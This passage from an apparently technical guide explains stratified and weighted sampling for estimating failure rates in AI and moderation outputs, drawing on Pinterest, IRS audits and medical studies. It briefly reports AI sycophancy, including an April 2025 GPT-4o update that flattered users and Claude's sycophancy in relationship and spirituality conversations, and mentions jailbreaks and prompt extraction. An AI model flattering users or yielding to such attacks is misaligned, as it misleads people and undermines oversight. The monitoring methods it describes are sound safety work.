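*w*ⱼ = *C*ⱼ^*ν* (*s*ⱼ^*γ* + *ε*)

Here *C*ⱼ is the number of views that day and *s*ⱼ is the classifier score. The exponents *ν* and *γ* control how strongly views and scores affect selection. Pinterest sets both to 1 in production, so a post's weight doubles when its views double and very nearly doubles when its score doubles. If *γ* is 0, the system ignores the score. On each draw, a post's chance of selection, *p*ⱼ, is its weight divided by the total weight of all posts.

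The system draws the sample with weighted reservoir sampling. It gives each post a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and a key of −log(*U*)/*w*ⱼ, then keeps the posts with the smallest keys. With *U* = 0.5, a post of weight 1 has a key of 0.69 and a post of weight 10 has a key of 0.069. If one post has ten times the weight of another, it is ten times as likely to have the smaller key.

Pinterest measures the share of views that go to violating posts. If *Y*ᵢ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

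*θ̂* = Σ (*C*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) / Σ (*C*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

Both sums run over the sampled posts. The formula is a *ratio estimator*, because the numerator estimates the views of violating posts and the denominator estimates all views. It can have a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. With Pinterest's settings, the views cancel and each sampled post counts in proportion to 1/(*s*ᵢ + *ε*). A violation with a score of 0.05 therefore counts about 16 times as much as one with a score of 0.8. Pinterest also stores each sampled post's views by country, part of the app and other categories, so one sample can provide estimates for all of them.

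Usually only one user sees a model's output, so *C* would be 1 for every output, which avoids a complication with very popular posts. In Efraimidis's example, two items are drawn from four with weights of 1, 1, 1 and 4. Strictly proportional selection would require the last item to have a selection probability of 8/7, which is impossible. Liu warns that estimates can be biased if a few videos have a large share of the views and the formula wrongly assumes that the same video can be drawn twice.

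### The floor under the score

The small constant *ε* in the weight formula ensures that even posts with a score of zero can be selected. Without it, the estimate would miss any violations among those posts. Pinterest also gives posts without a score a stand-in value, such as the day's median, so that new posts have a realistic chance of being selected.

The floor offers limited protection. Dobi and colleagues set it to one millionth in their simulations, so a post with a score of zero would be selected at about 1/200,000 the rate of an equally popular post with a score of 0.2. If the zero-score post were a violation, the sample would almost certainly miss it. In the rare case that the sample included it, that single post would dominate the estimate.

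Mixing in some ordinary random sampling is a stronger safeguard, and it also limits large weights in a stratified review. Liu suggests making between 10% and 50% of the draws without using the score. At 10%, no item's sampling weight can exceed ten times what it would be under ordinary sampling. A team looking for failures that its classifier doesn't recognize should prefer this to a tiny floor.

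### How much to rely on the score

Dobi and colleagues tested the exponent *γ* on an invented population of 300,000 posts, about 0.5% of them violations. For each setting, they drew 500 samples of 10,000 posts. They also tested *score drift*, in which a classifier becomes worse at separating violations from other posts, by making the two groups' scores overlap more. The table compares the results with those from sampling that ignores the score.

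| Setting | Violations in the sample | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Score ignored (*γ* = 0) | 0.5% | 100% |
| *γ* = 1 | 1.9% | 54% |
| *γ* = 2 | about 5% | 46% |
| *γ* = 4 | 20% | 157% |
| *γ* = 1, moderate drift | 1.2% | 69% |
| *γ* = 1, severe drift | 0.8% | 88% |

Using the score with *γ* = 1 raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by about 46%. Without the score, the same precision would take more than three times as many labels. With *γ* = 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with *γ* = 1 because a handful of low-scoring posts had such large sampling weights that they dominated the estimate. The effective sample size fell to about 1% of the draws. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest exponent that finds enough violations.

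The best exponent depends on what the scores mean. Liu shows that if the score were the true probability of a violation, selection should follow its square root (*γ* = 0.5), the same rule that sets Neyman quotas for rare failures. Scores are often not true probabilities, partly because engineers tend to train classifiers on data with extra violations. In the Pinterest simulation, a post with a score of 0.5 had only about a 0.5% chance of being a violation, which is why a larger exponent worked better. A team with enough past verdicts can estimate the failure rate at each score and use the square root of that rate, instead of finding an exponent by trial and error.

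In production, Dobi and colleagues compared sampling by views and score with sampling by views alone over a year of daily runs. Adding the score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. They don't give the interval widths for these runs. More violations in the sample don't guarantee a more precise estimate, since the simulation with *γ* = 4 raised the share about fortyfold but made the interval wider.

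### When the scores change

Severe drift made the interval 63% wider than with the original scores, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the violation rate. The interval was still 12% narrower than if the system had ignored the score. The effective sample size barely changed, so it didn't reveal the lost precision, but the number of violations in the sample fell, which is why Pinterest monitors both. The simulation blurred the scores of all posts and didn't test a new kind of violation that consistently gets very low scores.

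When Pinterest replaces its scoring model, it calculates the estimate once with the old scores and once with the new ones, and sometimes a third time without any scores. The estimates should agree within their statistical uncertainty, because the sampling weights correct for whichever scores the system used. Dobi and colleagues report modest changes in interval width but no jumps in the estimates.

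A small team would need to run this check for longer. Suppose it drew separate samples of 1,000 with the old and new scores in the running example. The two estimates would have to differ by about 0.39 percentage points, more than 80% of the true failure rate, for the difference to be statistically significant. After 30 days of drawing both samples, a difference of about 0.07 points would be enough.

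A change in the scores also doesn't show whether failures have become more common. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring practice, notes that a model's inputs can shift without its performance getting worse, and that stable inputs don't guarantee the model is still correct. Suppose the classifier in the running example flags 2,000 outputs one day instead of 1,000. If the extra outputs are as risky as the usual flagged ones, the overall failure rate has risen from 0.47% to 0.67%. If the classifier has started flagging ordinary outputs from stratum C, the overall rate hasn't changed, but the failure rate in A has fallen from 20% to 10%. Only the experts' verdicts can distinguish these cases. In 89 reviews of A, the experts would find about 18 failures in the first case and 9 in the second.

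Changes to the written standard can also look like changes in the failure rate. Pinterest records each version of its policies and labelling prompts, and periodically relabels old samples under the current version so that rates from different periods remain comparable.

### The smallest change a team can detect

Pinterest averages its daily estimates over seven days and compares one week with another. If each daily estimate has a standard error of *σ* and the errors are independent, the difference between two weekly averages has a standard error of *σ*√(2/7). The true change must be about 2.8 times that, or 1.5*σ*, for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. The margin of error for a single day is 1.96*σ*, so the smallest detectable weekly change is about 0.76 times the daily margin. If the daily margin is 8% of the violation rate, the team can detect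 a weekly change of about 6% of that rate.

Dobi and colleagues give typical figures for three policy areas. The smallest detectable change, as a share of the average violation rate, is 6.0% in one area with 50,000 labels a day, 6.5% in another with 100,000, and 5.0% in the third with 10,000. The areas differ in how common violations are and how well the classifier separates them from other content.

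A team relying on experts can detect only much larger changes. With 1,000 reviews a day under Neyman quotas, the smallest detectable weekly change in the running example is 0.21 percentage points, or 45% of the failure rate, so the team would probably notice if a fix cut failures in half. With 1,000 reviews a week, the smallest detectable change would be 0.56 points, which is larger than the failure rate.

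These calculations are optimistic because high estimates often occur on consecutive days, for example when a topic stays popular. If the correlation were 0.5 between consecutive days and halved with each further day, the standard error of a weekly average would be 56% larger than the formula gives. A detectable change of 6.0% would become about 9.4%. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a best case and check it against past fluctuations.

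Pinterest alerts a member of staff when a weekly shift exceeds the smallest detectable change for that policy area. An alarm set at that level would catch a true change of the same size only about half the time, because random error is as likely to make the change look smaller as larger. To catch such a change 80% of the time, the threshold must be about 70% of the smallest detectable change. Lowering it that far raises the false-alarm rate from about 0.5% to 5% per comparison, or two or three false alarms a year for each weekly series.

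*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the team checks. Before deployment, the team calculates an upper confidence limit for the normal failure rate. After each batch of verdicts, it calculates a lower confidence limit for the average failure rate since deployment. The alarm goes off when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. Labels from an automatic judge can tighten both limits, and the method uses human labels to correct for the judge's errors.

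This guarantee makes the alarm slow to react to late changes. If the failure rate doubled after 50 normal weeks, then five weeks later the average since deployment would be only 9% above normal. Zhang and colleagues also assume that each batch of human labels is an ordinary random sample, so a team using stratified reviews would have to adapt the method.

### Strata or smooth probabilities?

Smooth probabilities let a team treat scores of 0.6 and 0.9 differently without putting them in separate strata, but the gain in precision may be small. When Barnett split each of the four scored strata in the YouTube example in two, the standard error fell by only 4%. A few score bins with good quotas might therefore have provided much of the benefit in Pinterest's simulation.

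With strata, a team that needs 50 medical outputs a day can guarantee that number by setting a quota, whereas smooth selection might produce 35 one day and 65 the next. Every reviewed output in a stratum also has the same weight, so the team can report "6 failures in 280 reviews" and a reader can check the calculation. With smooth selection, two failures can have very different weights, and a few low-scoring ones can shift the whole estimate.

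Liu points out that broad strata also make it easier to combine results from days that used different versions of the classifier, because retraining changes most scores slightly but moves few items to a different stratum.

A team can also combine the two approaches by selecting outputs with smooth probabilities and then post-stratifying the sample by score band. Liu reports that on YouTube this combination more than tripled the violations in the sample and narrowed the intervals by more than 30%. For a team with only a few hundred expert reviews a day, fixed quotas in a few strata are simpler and probably almost as precise.

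## Which failures can a choice of strata hide?

If every output has a known, nonzero chance of review, the estimated failure rate is unbiased for any choice of strata. But the strata still strongly affect which failures experts read. A team can publish a sound estimate without having seen any examples of the most common failure in its largest stratum.

Suppose that 60 of the 90 failures in stratum C of the running example are bad advice about home wiring, a subject nobody thought to track. C contains 3,000 outputs on wiring, so 2% of them are failures. Under Neyman quotas, experts read 631 of C's 90,000 outputs, including about 21 on wiring. The chance that they see none of the 60 failures is (1 − 631/90,000)⁶⁰, or 66%. There is only a 7% chance that they see two or more, which might make someone suspect a pattern.

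If wiring had its own stratum with 100 reviews, experts would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one failure and a 60% chance of seeing two or more. Taking those 100 reviews from C's quota would also lower the standard error of the overall estimate from 0.14 to 0.12 percentage points, because failures are nearly 60 times as common in the wiring answers as in the rest of C.

Repeated testing of a single model also shows that a sample can measure the failure rate accurately and still miss many failures. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, answered 5,694 test prompts five times each, and 7.50% of its answers were unsafe. With 150 answers per prompt, the rate was 7.54%, but the number of prompts that had produced at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554.

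### Failures in outputs that nobody reviews

Doctors mostly order biopsies for patients whose scans look abnormal, so a study of biopsied patients will exaggerate the share of cancers that the scan detects. This is called *verification bias*, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates the problem with 500 imaginary patients.

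Of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those 75 have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those 40 have cancer. Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But each biopsied patient with a normal scan represents ten patients, while each one with an abnormal scan represents 1.33. With these weights, the scan detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

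The correction uses the same weights as a stratified estimate and is unstable for the same reason. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected figure would have been 77%. If they had found none, it would have been 100%.

A team that judges its classifier by the raw review counts fails to correct for how the outputs were sampled. Suppose the experts in the running example find 18 failures in A, 6 in B and 1 in C. The classifier flagged 18 of these 25 failures, or 72%. With sampling weights, the estimate is 38%, fairly close to the true 43%. But the weighted estimate would have been 51% if the experts had found no failures in C, and 30% if they had found two.

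If experts review only the flagged outputs, the classifier appears to catch every failure. Choi and colleagues give a formula for what reviewers can then conclude from the labels alone. Suppose the classifier flags 1,000 of 100,000 outputs, and experts review all 1,000 and find 200 failures. The overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.2%, if all the unflagged outputs are fine, to 99.2%, if they are all failures. Only a random sample of the unflagged outputs can narrow that range without assumptions about them.

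Having experts read the flagged outputs while an automatic judge checks the rest is only a partial solution. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the medical equivalent, in which patients who test positive get a better reference test than those who test negative. This makes the original test look better than it is, both at detecting disease and at ruling it out.

Even when people check the unflagged outputs, the result is easy to misread. For *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), a language model searched posts by AI agents for private details about the agents' owners. Annotators then checked 361 of the 34,987 posts in which the model had found nothing, and 6 of them (1.7%) contained a disclosure. The paper calls this the false negative rate, but that term normally means the share of all disclosures that the model missed. At that rate, the model would have missed about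 580 disclosures in total. If it had correctly found another 580, its false negative rate in the usual sense would be 50%.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) combined targeted review with a random sample to audit Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. An automatic judge screened 20,000 conversations four times each. Clinicians reviewed only conversations that the judge had flagged and Ash's own safety classifier had missed. They read 344, confirmed that 80 involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and found three in which Ash had offered no crisis resources.

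In the first half of the audit, a conversation went to the clinicians if the judge flagged it in at least one of four runs. This produced more false alarms than they could keep up with, so the threshold rose to three flags in the second half. The judge had flagged all three failures at least three times, so the stricter rule would have caught them too.

This procedure can't find failures that the judge misses. Clinicians therefore also read 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without seeing the automatic results. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in each. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%, which would be 100 failures in the 20,000 conversations. Six cases are also too few to estimate well how often Ash fails a user at risk, since even a 39% failure rate would give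 six successes in a row 5% of the time.

Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that 600 conversations may be too few to reveal a rare kind of miss. They also studied only users who had agreed to share data, and four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI. Still, the random sample is the audit's best evidence about conversations the judge did not flag.

### Datasets that a classifier filtered first

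Public datasets can have blind spots of this kind, and teams that train or test classifiers on those datasets inherit them. For *ToxicChat* (2023), Lin, Wang and colleagues collected messages people sent to the chatbot Vicuna. To save work, they ran the messages through Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector, and treated every message scoring below about 0.04 as harmless. This removed 4,668 of the first 7,599 messages before any person labeled them.

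In a trial with 720 messages, the cutoff on Perspective's score missed only 1 of 48 toxic ones. But Lin and colleagues had chosen the cutoff using the same trial, and with so few toxic messages the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. They then tested other detectors only on messages that people had labeled, so a detector was not penalized for missing toxic messages that Perspective had also scored as harmless. Labeling a random 300 of the 4,668 unlabeled messages and counting each about 16 times would have let the tests account for these misses, while still saving more than half of the annotation work.

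Older datasets often began with a keyword search, because random posts contain so little abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined a popular collection of tweets with many sexist remarks about women as football commentators, where words such as "football" and "commentator" appeared almost exclusively in abusive tweets. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this collection and tested it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier labeled 70% of them abusive, but at most 5% were.

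If a team used that classifier to form strata, ordinary sports conversations would fill its high-risk stratum. Experts would spend much of their time on harmless outputs and would review abuse on other subjects at the low rate meant for safe outputs.

Changing the classifier can also change which outputs count as risky. *ShareChat* (2025) compared two widely used toxicity detectors on the same chatbot conversations and found that their results differed substantially.

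### Bad subgroups inside broad categories

A category can have an acceptable overall failure rate even though one part of it has a high one. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) calls this *hidden stratification*. Developers usually label medical images with broad diagnoses that cover very different cases. A model's performance on clinically important subsets could differ by as much as 20%, which the broad labels didn't show.

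A team can't always solve this by sorting on more of the information it already has. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that important failures in medical imaging don't always follow the metadata developers can most easily get. The same is true of the wiring example if the team can sort only by language, product and age group.

Anthropic studied how people ask its model Claude for personal guidance and found large differences within that single category. Willison's *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”* quotes the results. A classifier found that Claude was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree or to praise, in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. If experts reviewed 100 conversations from a single stratum for personal guidance, they would find about nine failures. If 5% of the conversations were about spirituality, about two of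 the nine would concern it, too few to stand out.

*HarmProfile* (2026) found that leading models differ in which harm categories their risk is concentrated in, so an overall safety score is a poor guide to where a particular model fails.

OpenAI found two weak areas when it created new categories. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model on difficult test conversations, where a score of 1 means that no response broke the company's rules. The August version scored 0.874 on conversations about suicidal intent, an established category, but 0.507 on a new test set for emotional reliance and 0.273 on another for other mental health problems. The October version scored above 0.9 on all three. A good score in one category can therefore reveal little about a neighboring one. Because the test conversations were difficult, these scores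 do not measure failure rates in ordinary traffic.

Reviewers can also miss a failure because the written standard doesn't mention it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company soon withdrew it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the tests before launch had generally looked good, but none of the deployment evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Different strata would not have helped reviewers whose standard allowed flattery. A box on the review form for anything else that seems wrong is easy to add, but it only helps if someone reads what the experts write in it.

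### Outputs in the wrong stratum

Automatic sorting is sometimes very inaccurate. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) describes a classifier that sorted reports of security incidents involving language models into categories. A reviewer found that only about one in eight of the incidents in its worst category belonged there. If a team used this category as a stratum and reviewed 200 outputs from it, only about 25 would be the kind it wanted. Some incidents also fit two categories, because attackers may expose a system's hidden instructions to write a more effective attack.

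A wrong label changes an output's chance of review, though it doesn't bias the overall estimate. Suppose the domain classifier in the running example misses a fifth of all outputs in sensitive domains, so 2,250 of them end up in C. If these fail at the same 2% rate as the outputs in B, they account for 45 of C's 90 failures. On average, experts would find 1.4 of those 45 at B's sampling rate, but only 0.3 at C's.

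Sorting errors can bias the estimate if the strata also determine who reviews each output. If doctors review B and general moderators review C, a moderator may accept a medical answer missorted into C that a doctor would reject. If the moderators accepted all 45 failures of this kind, the estimated failure rate would average 0.43% instead of 0.47%. Moderators therefore need a way to pass outputs to a specialist, and those outputs should keep their original weights.

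Sorting by the user's request can also lead people to confuse a harmful request with a harmful response. ToxicChat has one label for toxicity and another for jailbreaking, in which a user tries to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. *CourtGuard* (2026), which tests a system for applying safety policies, found that combining the two labels into one verdict creates disagreements, especially when the chatbot refuses the request. In those cases the user has attempted a jailbreak but the response is harmless. A team can reasonably put such conversations in a high-risk stratum, as long as its written standard requires experts to judge the response and not the request.

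### When reviews train the next classifier

Teams often use the experts' verdicts to retrain the classifier that selects outputs for review. If experts review only flagged outputs, the retraining data contains no examples of the failures that the old classifier missed, so the next round of reviews won't reveal them either.

Stratified review weakens this loop but doesn't remove it. With 1,000 reviews a day under Neyman quotas, the experts in the running example would find about 720 failures in 30 days. Only about 13 of them (2%) would concern wiring, although wiring accounts for 13% of all failures in the traffic. Engineers can correct the proportions by applying the sampling weights during training, but each wiring failure would then count 143 times, and the classifier might learn the details of those 13 conversations instead of the general problem.

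Research on hate speech suggests that classifiers depend on what people have labeled before. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (*HateDay*, 2024) had annotators label 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day, across eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Public detectors had an average precision, a combined measure of accuracy and coverage, of 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on existing academic datasets.

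The detectors did better where the groups targeted in existing datasets more closely matched those targeted in real tweets, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples. The amount of labeled data had no significant correlation with performance. Political hate was common in the real tweets but relatively rare in the datasets. In 10 of the 12 samples, it was overrepresented among the hateful tweets that the best detector failed to rank in its top 1%.

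These correlations rest on only 12 samples, one of which had just 31 hateful tweets, so they don't prove that past labeling caused the misses. Even so, the results are a strong argument against reviewing only the highest scores. In most of the samples, reviewing the top 1% of tweets would have caught between 20% and 40% of the hateful tweets. Catching more than 80% would have required reviewing at least 10% of all tweets. In the audit of Pali translations, too, most major errors lay outside the riskiest fifth.

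### What the remedies cost

The table applies several remedies to the wiring example. Each design has 1,000 reviews in total. The middle column gives the chance that experts see at least one of the 60 wiring failures in a day.

| Design | Chance of seeing a wiring failure | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman quotas, with 631 reviews in C | 34% | 0.14 |
| Quotas from a pilot that found no failures in C, which leave C with 50 reviews | 3% | 0.41 |
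| The same pilot, with a minimum of 450 reviews in C | 26% | 0.15 |
| An "other" stratum that includes all the wiring outputs | 70% | 0.13 |
| An "other" stratum that includes none of them | 28% | 0.15 |
| A parallel random sample of 200 | 37% | 0.16 |
| C split into 30 topics with proportional quotas | 34% | 0.14 |
| Wiring as its own stratum, with 100 of C's reviews | 87% | 0.12 |

A minimum review rate is the most important remedy because without it some failures have no chance of being found. It reduces precision only slightly, but it doesn't make a hidden problem easy to see. For a 95% chance of finding a wiring failure, experts would have to read about 4,400 outputs from C in one day, or 631 a day for a week. Someone should therefore read the failures from several weeks together, since two wiring failures found five days apart are easy to overlook.

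*An "other" stratum* holds outputs that fit no category or look unlike anything experts have reviewed before. In the table, it contains 10,000 outputs from C and gets 200 of C's 631 reviews. If the hidden problem is in this stratum, reviewers are much more likely to find it. If it isn't, they are slightly less likely to find it because the rest of C gets fewer reviews. Since the loss is small, the stratum is probably worth adding if a team can identify unusual outputs reasonably well.

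*A parallel random sample* is drawn from all outputs without using the strata. It barely improves the chance of finding wiring failures, and 200 random outputs would contain only about one failure of any kind. The standard error in the table is for the other 800 reviews alone, and combining both samples would lower it to 0.15. The main benefit of the random sample is that it checks the sampling process. For example, a random sample from the full log could include outputs that a software error had left out of every stratum, which the stratified sample would always miss.

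*A second stratification* sorts the outputs by a different variable, such as topic. If each of 30 topics in C gets the same sampling rate as before, experts are no more likely to see a wiring failure. Giving 100 reviews to one topic at a time, in rotation, doesn't change the expected number of wiring failures found over a full cycle either, but it puts more of them in front of the experts on the same day, which makes a pattern easier to recognize. To find more failures with the same budget, the team needs evidence about which topics are risky.

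Anthropic looked for such evidence with a tool that groups conversations by topic, described in *Clio* (2024). Its researchers had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each topic's average rating with the share of its conversations that the company's safety classifiers had flagged. The two generally agreed (correlation 0.71). Topics with high ratings but few flags suggested blind spots in the classifiers. For example, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

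Anthropic treated Claude's ratings as correct in this comparison, so a failure that Claude didn't recognize would stay hidden. A rating of how concerning a conversation is might also miss wiring advice that sounds helpful but is wrong. The method depends on patterns across many conversations, and Anthropic warns that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

Reviewing the outputs on which two models disagree can catch fewer mistakes than reviewing outputs at random. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) used a language model to label 898 conversations between software developers as toxic or not. A second model disagreed on 87 of them. Reviewing those 87 would have caught only 5% of the first model's mistakes, about half as many as reviewing 87 conversations at random. A classifier trained on features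 such as escalating tension and subtle criticism caught 69% of the mistakes with 80 reviews, but that still left nearly a third in conversations it didn't select.

*Splitting a stratum after a surprise* gives the largest improvement in the table, but the team has to discover the problem first. After the tests on sensitive conversations, for example, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests. Software can help suggest new groups. *EvalTree* (2025) describes a method that arranges test questions in a tree of increasingly specific skills and picks out the branches where a model does significantly worse. With only 25 failures, however, such a search could easily pick out groups where the model did badly by chance.

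The reviews that revealed a problem tend to overstate how common it is. In the running example, the team would notice wiring only on days when it found at least one failure among about 21 wiring outputs. On those days, the apparent failure rate for wiring would average 5.8%, nearly three times the true 2%. The team should keep the original strata for that day's overall estimate and draw a fresh sample from the new stratum the next day. It also shouldn't drop the new stratum after one sample with no failures, because 100 reviews of wiring outputs would contain none 13% of the time.

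## Should reviews catch failures or measure them?

Catching failures and measuring them need different quotas. Each extra random review in a stratum finds *p*ₕ failures on average, where *p*ₕ is the stratum's failure rate, however many outputs experts have already read there. A team that only wants to find failures will therefore expect to find the most by reading all of the stratum with the highest failure rate before starting on the next. For measurement, each extra review in a stratum improves the estimate less than the one before, so it is best to spread the reviews over every stratum.

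A team that wants both can decide how much extra variance it would accept for each additional failure found. The derivation behind Neyman allocation then gives quotas proportional to

*N*ₕ*S*ₕ / √(1 − *k* *p*ₕ)

where *k* is larger the more the team values finding failures. If *k* is 0, these are the Neyman quotas. As *k* approaches 5 in the running example, the quota for stratum A, where 20% of outputs fail, climbs steeply until it covers the whole stratum. The ratio between the quotas for B and C changes by only about 5%.

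Moving reviews to A reduces precision only a little at first. With 500 of the 1,000 reviews in A and the rest split between B and C by Neyman's formula, experts find about 103 failures, compared with 24 under the original Neyman quotas. The standard error rises from 0.14 to 0.18 percentage points, still below the 0.22 from simple random sampling. A could get about 640 reviews before the estimate became less precise than one from a simple random sample.

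Random review is a slow way to find rare failures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing whether an AI company's staff understand the research that AI does for them. If 5% of projects would fail, 45 random audits give a 90% chance of catching at least one. At the running example's failure rate of 0.47%, a 90% chance requires about 490 reviews. The proposal therefore recommends using warning signs to detect failures early, along with some random or stratified audits to track trends.

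### The Pali sample with different quotas

The audit of Pali translations shows the conflict in real data. Metzger reviewed 500 translations from each of six risk strata, including the 500 riskiest. The table shows the calculated results of allocating the same 3,000 reviews in other ways.

| Design | Reviews, from riskiest stratum to safest | Major errors found | Standard error (percentage points) |
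|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 32, 568, 600, 600, 600, 600 on average | 88 | 0.30 |
| Neyman quotas | 90, 743, 679, 440, 550, 498 | 110 | 0.28 |
| Metzger's sample | 500 each | 207 | 0.31 |
| Top 500 in full, Neyman quotas below | 500, 638, 584, 378, 472, 428 | 213 | 0.30 |
| The 3,000 highest-ranked | 500, 2,500, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 255 or more | No estimate |

These figures assume that each stratum's true error rate equals the rate in Metzger's sample and that the panel of language models judged every translation correctly. They include the finite-population correction. The Neyman quotas also benefit from hindsight, since they use error rates that nobody knew before the review.

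The last row assumes that errors are spread evenly through the second stratum, where the panel found major errors in 4.6% of the sample. If the ranking works within that stratum too, its top 2,500 translations contain more errors than an even spread would give. The 95% interval for the 4.6% is 3.1% to 6.8%, which would put the total between about 220 and 310.

Switching from Metzger's sample to Neyman quotas would cut the standard error by 8% but find only slightly more than half as many errors. Reviewing all of the top 500 is a good trade-off here because the stratum is tiny and more than a quarter of its translations have major errors. Reviewing all of the top 1,500 and drawing the other 1,500 reviews at random from the rest is a much worse trade-off. It would find only about 16 more errors and raise the standard error from 0.30 to 0.38.

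### How much a ranking catches

Reviewing the 3,000 highest-ranked translations would catch only about 19% of the estimated 1,363 major errors. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give a formula for the error rate among the outputs that nobody reviews:

*p*(1 − *R*)/(1 − *b*)

Here *p* is the overall error rate, *R* is the share of errors that the reviews catch and *b* is the share of outputs reviewed. For the Pali translations, the error rate would be 2.9% overall and 2.5% among the unreviewed translations. A team that reviewed only the top 3,000 couldn't calculate these rates, because it wouldn't know *p* or *R*.

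The formula also shows why a team should judge a ranking at the team's own budget. Researchers often compare rankings by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen correct answer. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given error rate, AUROC depends on the average share of errors caught across all budgets, so a budget of 80% counts as much as one of 5%. They compared a model's stated confidence in its answers to math problems with a small classifier that read the model's internal activity. For one model, the two rankings did not clearly differ in AUROC, but at a 5% budget the classifier caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

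A better ranking can improve detection more than extra reviews do. A revised version of Metzger's score, which relied mainly on how unusual the Pali passage was, would raise the share of major errors caught in the top fifth of translations from 40% to about 61%, or to 55% on passages not used to fit it. Quality scores from three stronger language models looked better still. Reviewing the 10% of the 3,000 sampled translations that those scores ranked riskiest caught 81.6% of all the major errors. But the same models also formed the panel that decided what counted as an error, so this figure probably overstates how well their scores find errors.

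When a model's answers vary between attempts, a ranking can also help decide which prompts to test again. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, a classifier trained on five answers per prompt ranked the prompts that had not yet failed. Testing the top tenth further found 25.4% of the hidden failures for one model and 18.7% for another, compared with 10% for a random tenth.

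### A precedent in tax audits

The closest worked-out precedent comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. It audited a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate how much tax people failed to pay, and separately selected other returns by risk score to recover money. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues worked with the agency to test whether one set of audits could do both in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022).

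The agency already used the random audits to build its risk scores, but it didn't use the risk-selected audits to improve those scores or to estimate unpaid individual income tax. Random audits burden honest taxpayers. In the experiment, 53% of randomly selected audits led to no meaningful change in the tax owed, compared with about 38% of audits under the best targeted methods.

Henderson and colleagues proposed *Adaptive Bin Sampling*. Suppose the agency can audit *K* returns in a year and wants to choose *ζ* of them purely for their expected revenue. The procedure has seven steps:

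1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would recover.
2. The agency selects the *ζ* returns with the highest predictions.
3. It converts the other predictions into weights with a function that preserves their order, such as exp(*αr̂*), where *r̂* is the prediction.
4. It groups returns with similar weights into strata, each with at least *K* − *ζ* returns.
5. It gives each stratum a chance of selection, *π*ₕ, in proportion to its average weight. A setting called the trim can guarantee every stratum a minimum chance.
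6. It makes *K* − *ζ* draws. Each draw picks a stratum using those chances, then a return at random within it.
7. When the audits are complete, the agency estimates the average unpaid tax and retrains the model on all the results.

Raising the parameter *α* increases both revenue and variance. With predictions scaled from 0 to 1, an *α* of 0.1 makes the highest possible weight only 1.1 times the lowest, so the strata have similar chances of being sampled. An *α* of 5 makes it 148 times the lowest. More audits then go to returns with high predictions, and the few audits of returns with low predictions get very large sampling weights. Increasing *ζ* has a similar effect because it leaves fewer random draws.

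The estimate of average unpaid tax is unbiased because the agency knows every return's chance of selection. If *r*ᵢ is the amount the audit of return *i* recovers, the estimate is

(1/*N*) [Σ *r*ᵢ (the top *ζ*) + Σ *r*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ (the others)]

where *π*ᵢ = (*K* − *ζ*)*π*ₕ/*N*ₕ for a return in stratum *h*. This is the Horvitz–Thompson formula, with the top returns counting once because the agency is certain to audit them.

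### Revenue, bias and variance

To test the method, Henderson and colleagues treated the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population. In each simulated year, a method could select 600 of more than 10,000 returns to audit. Results arrived a year later, so every method selected returns at random for the first two years. The team repeated the experiment with 20 different subsets of the data.

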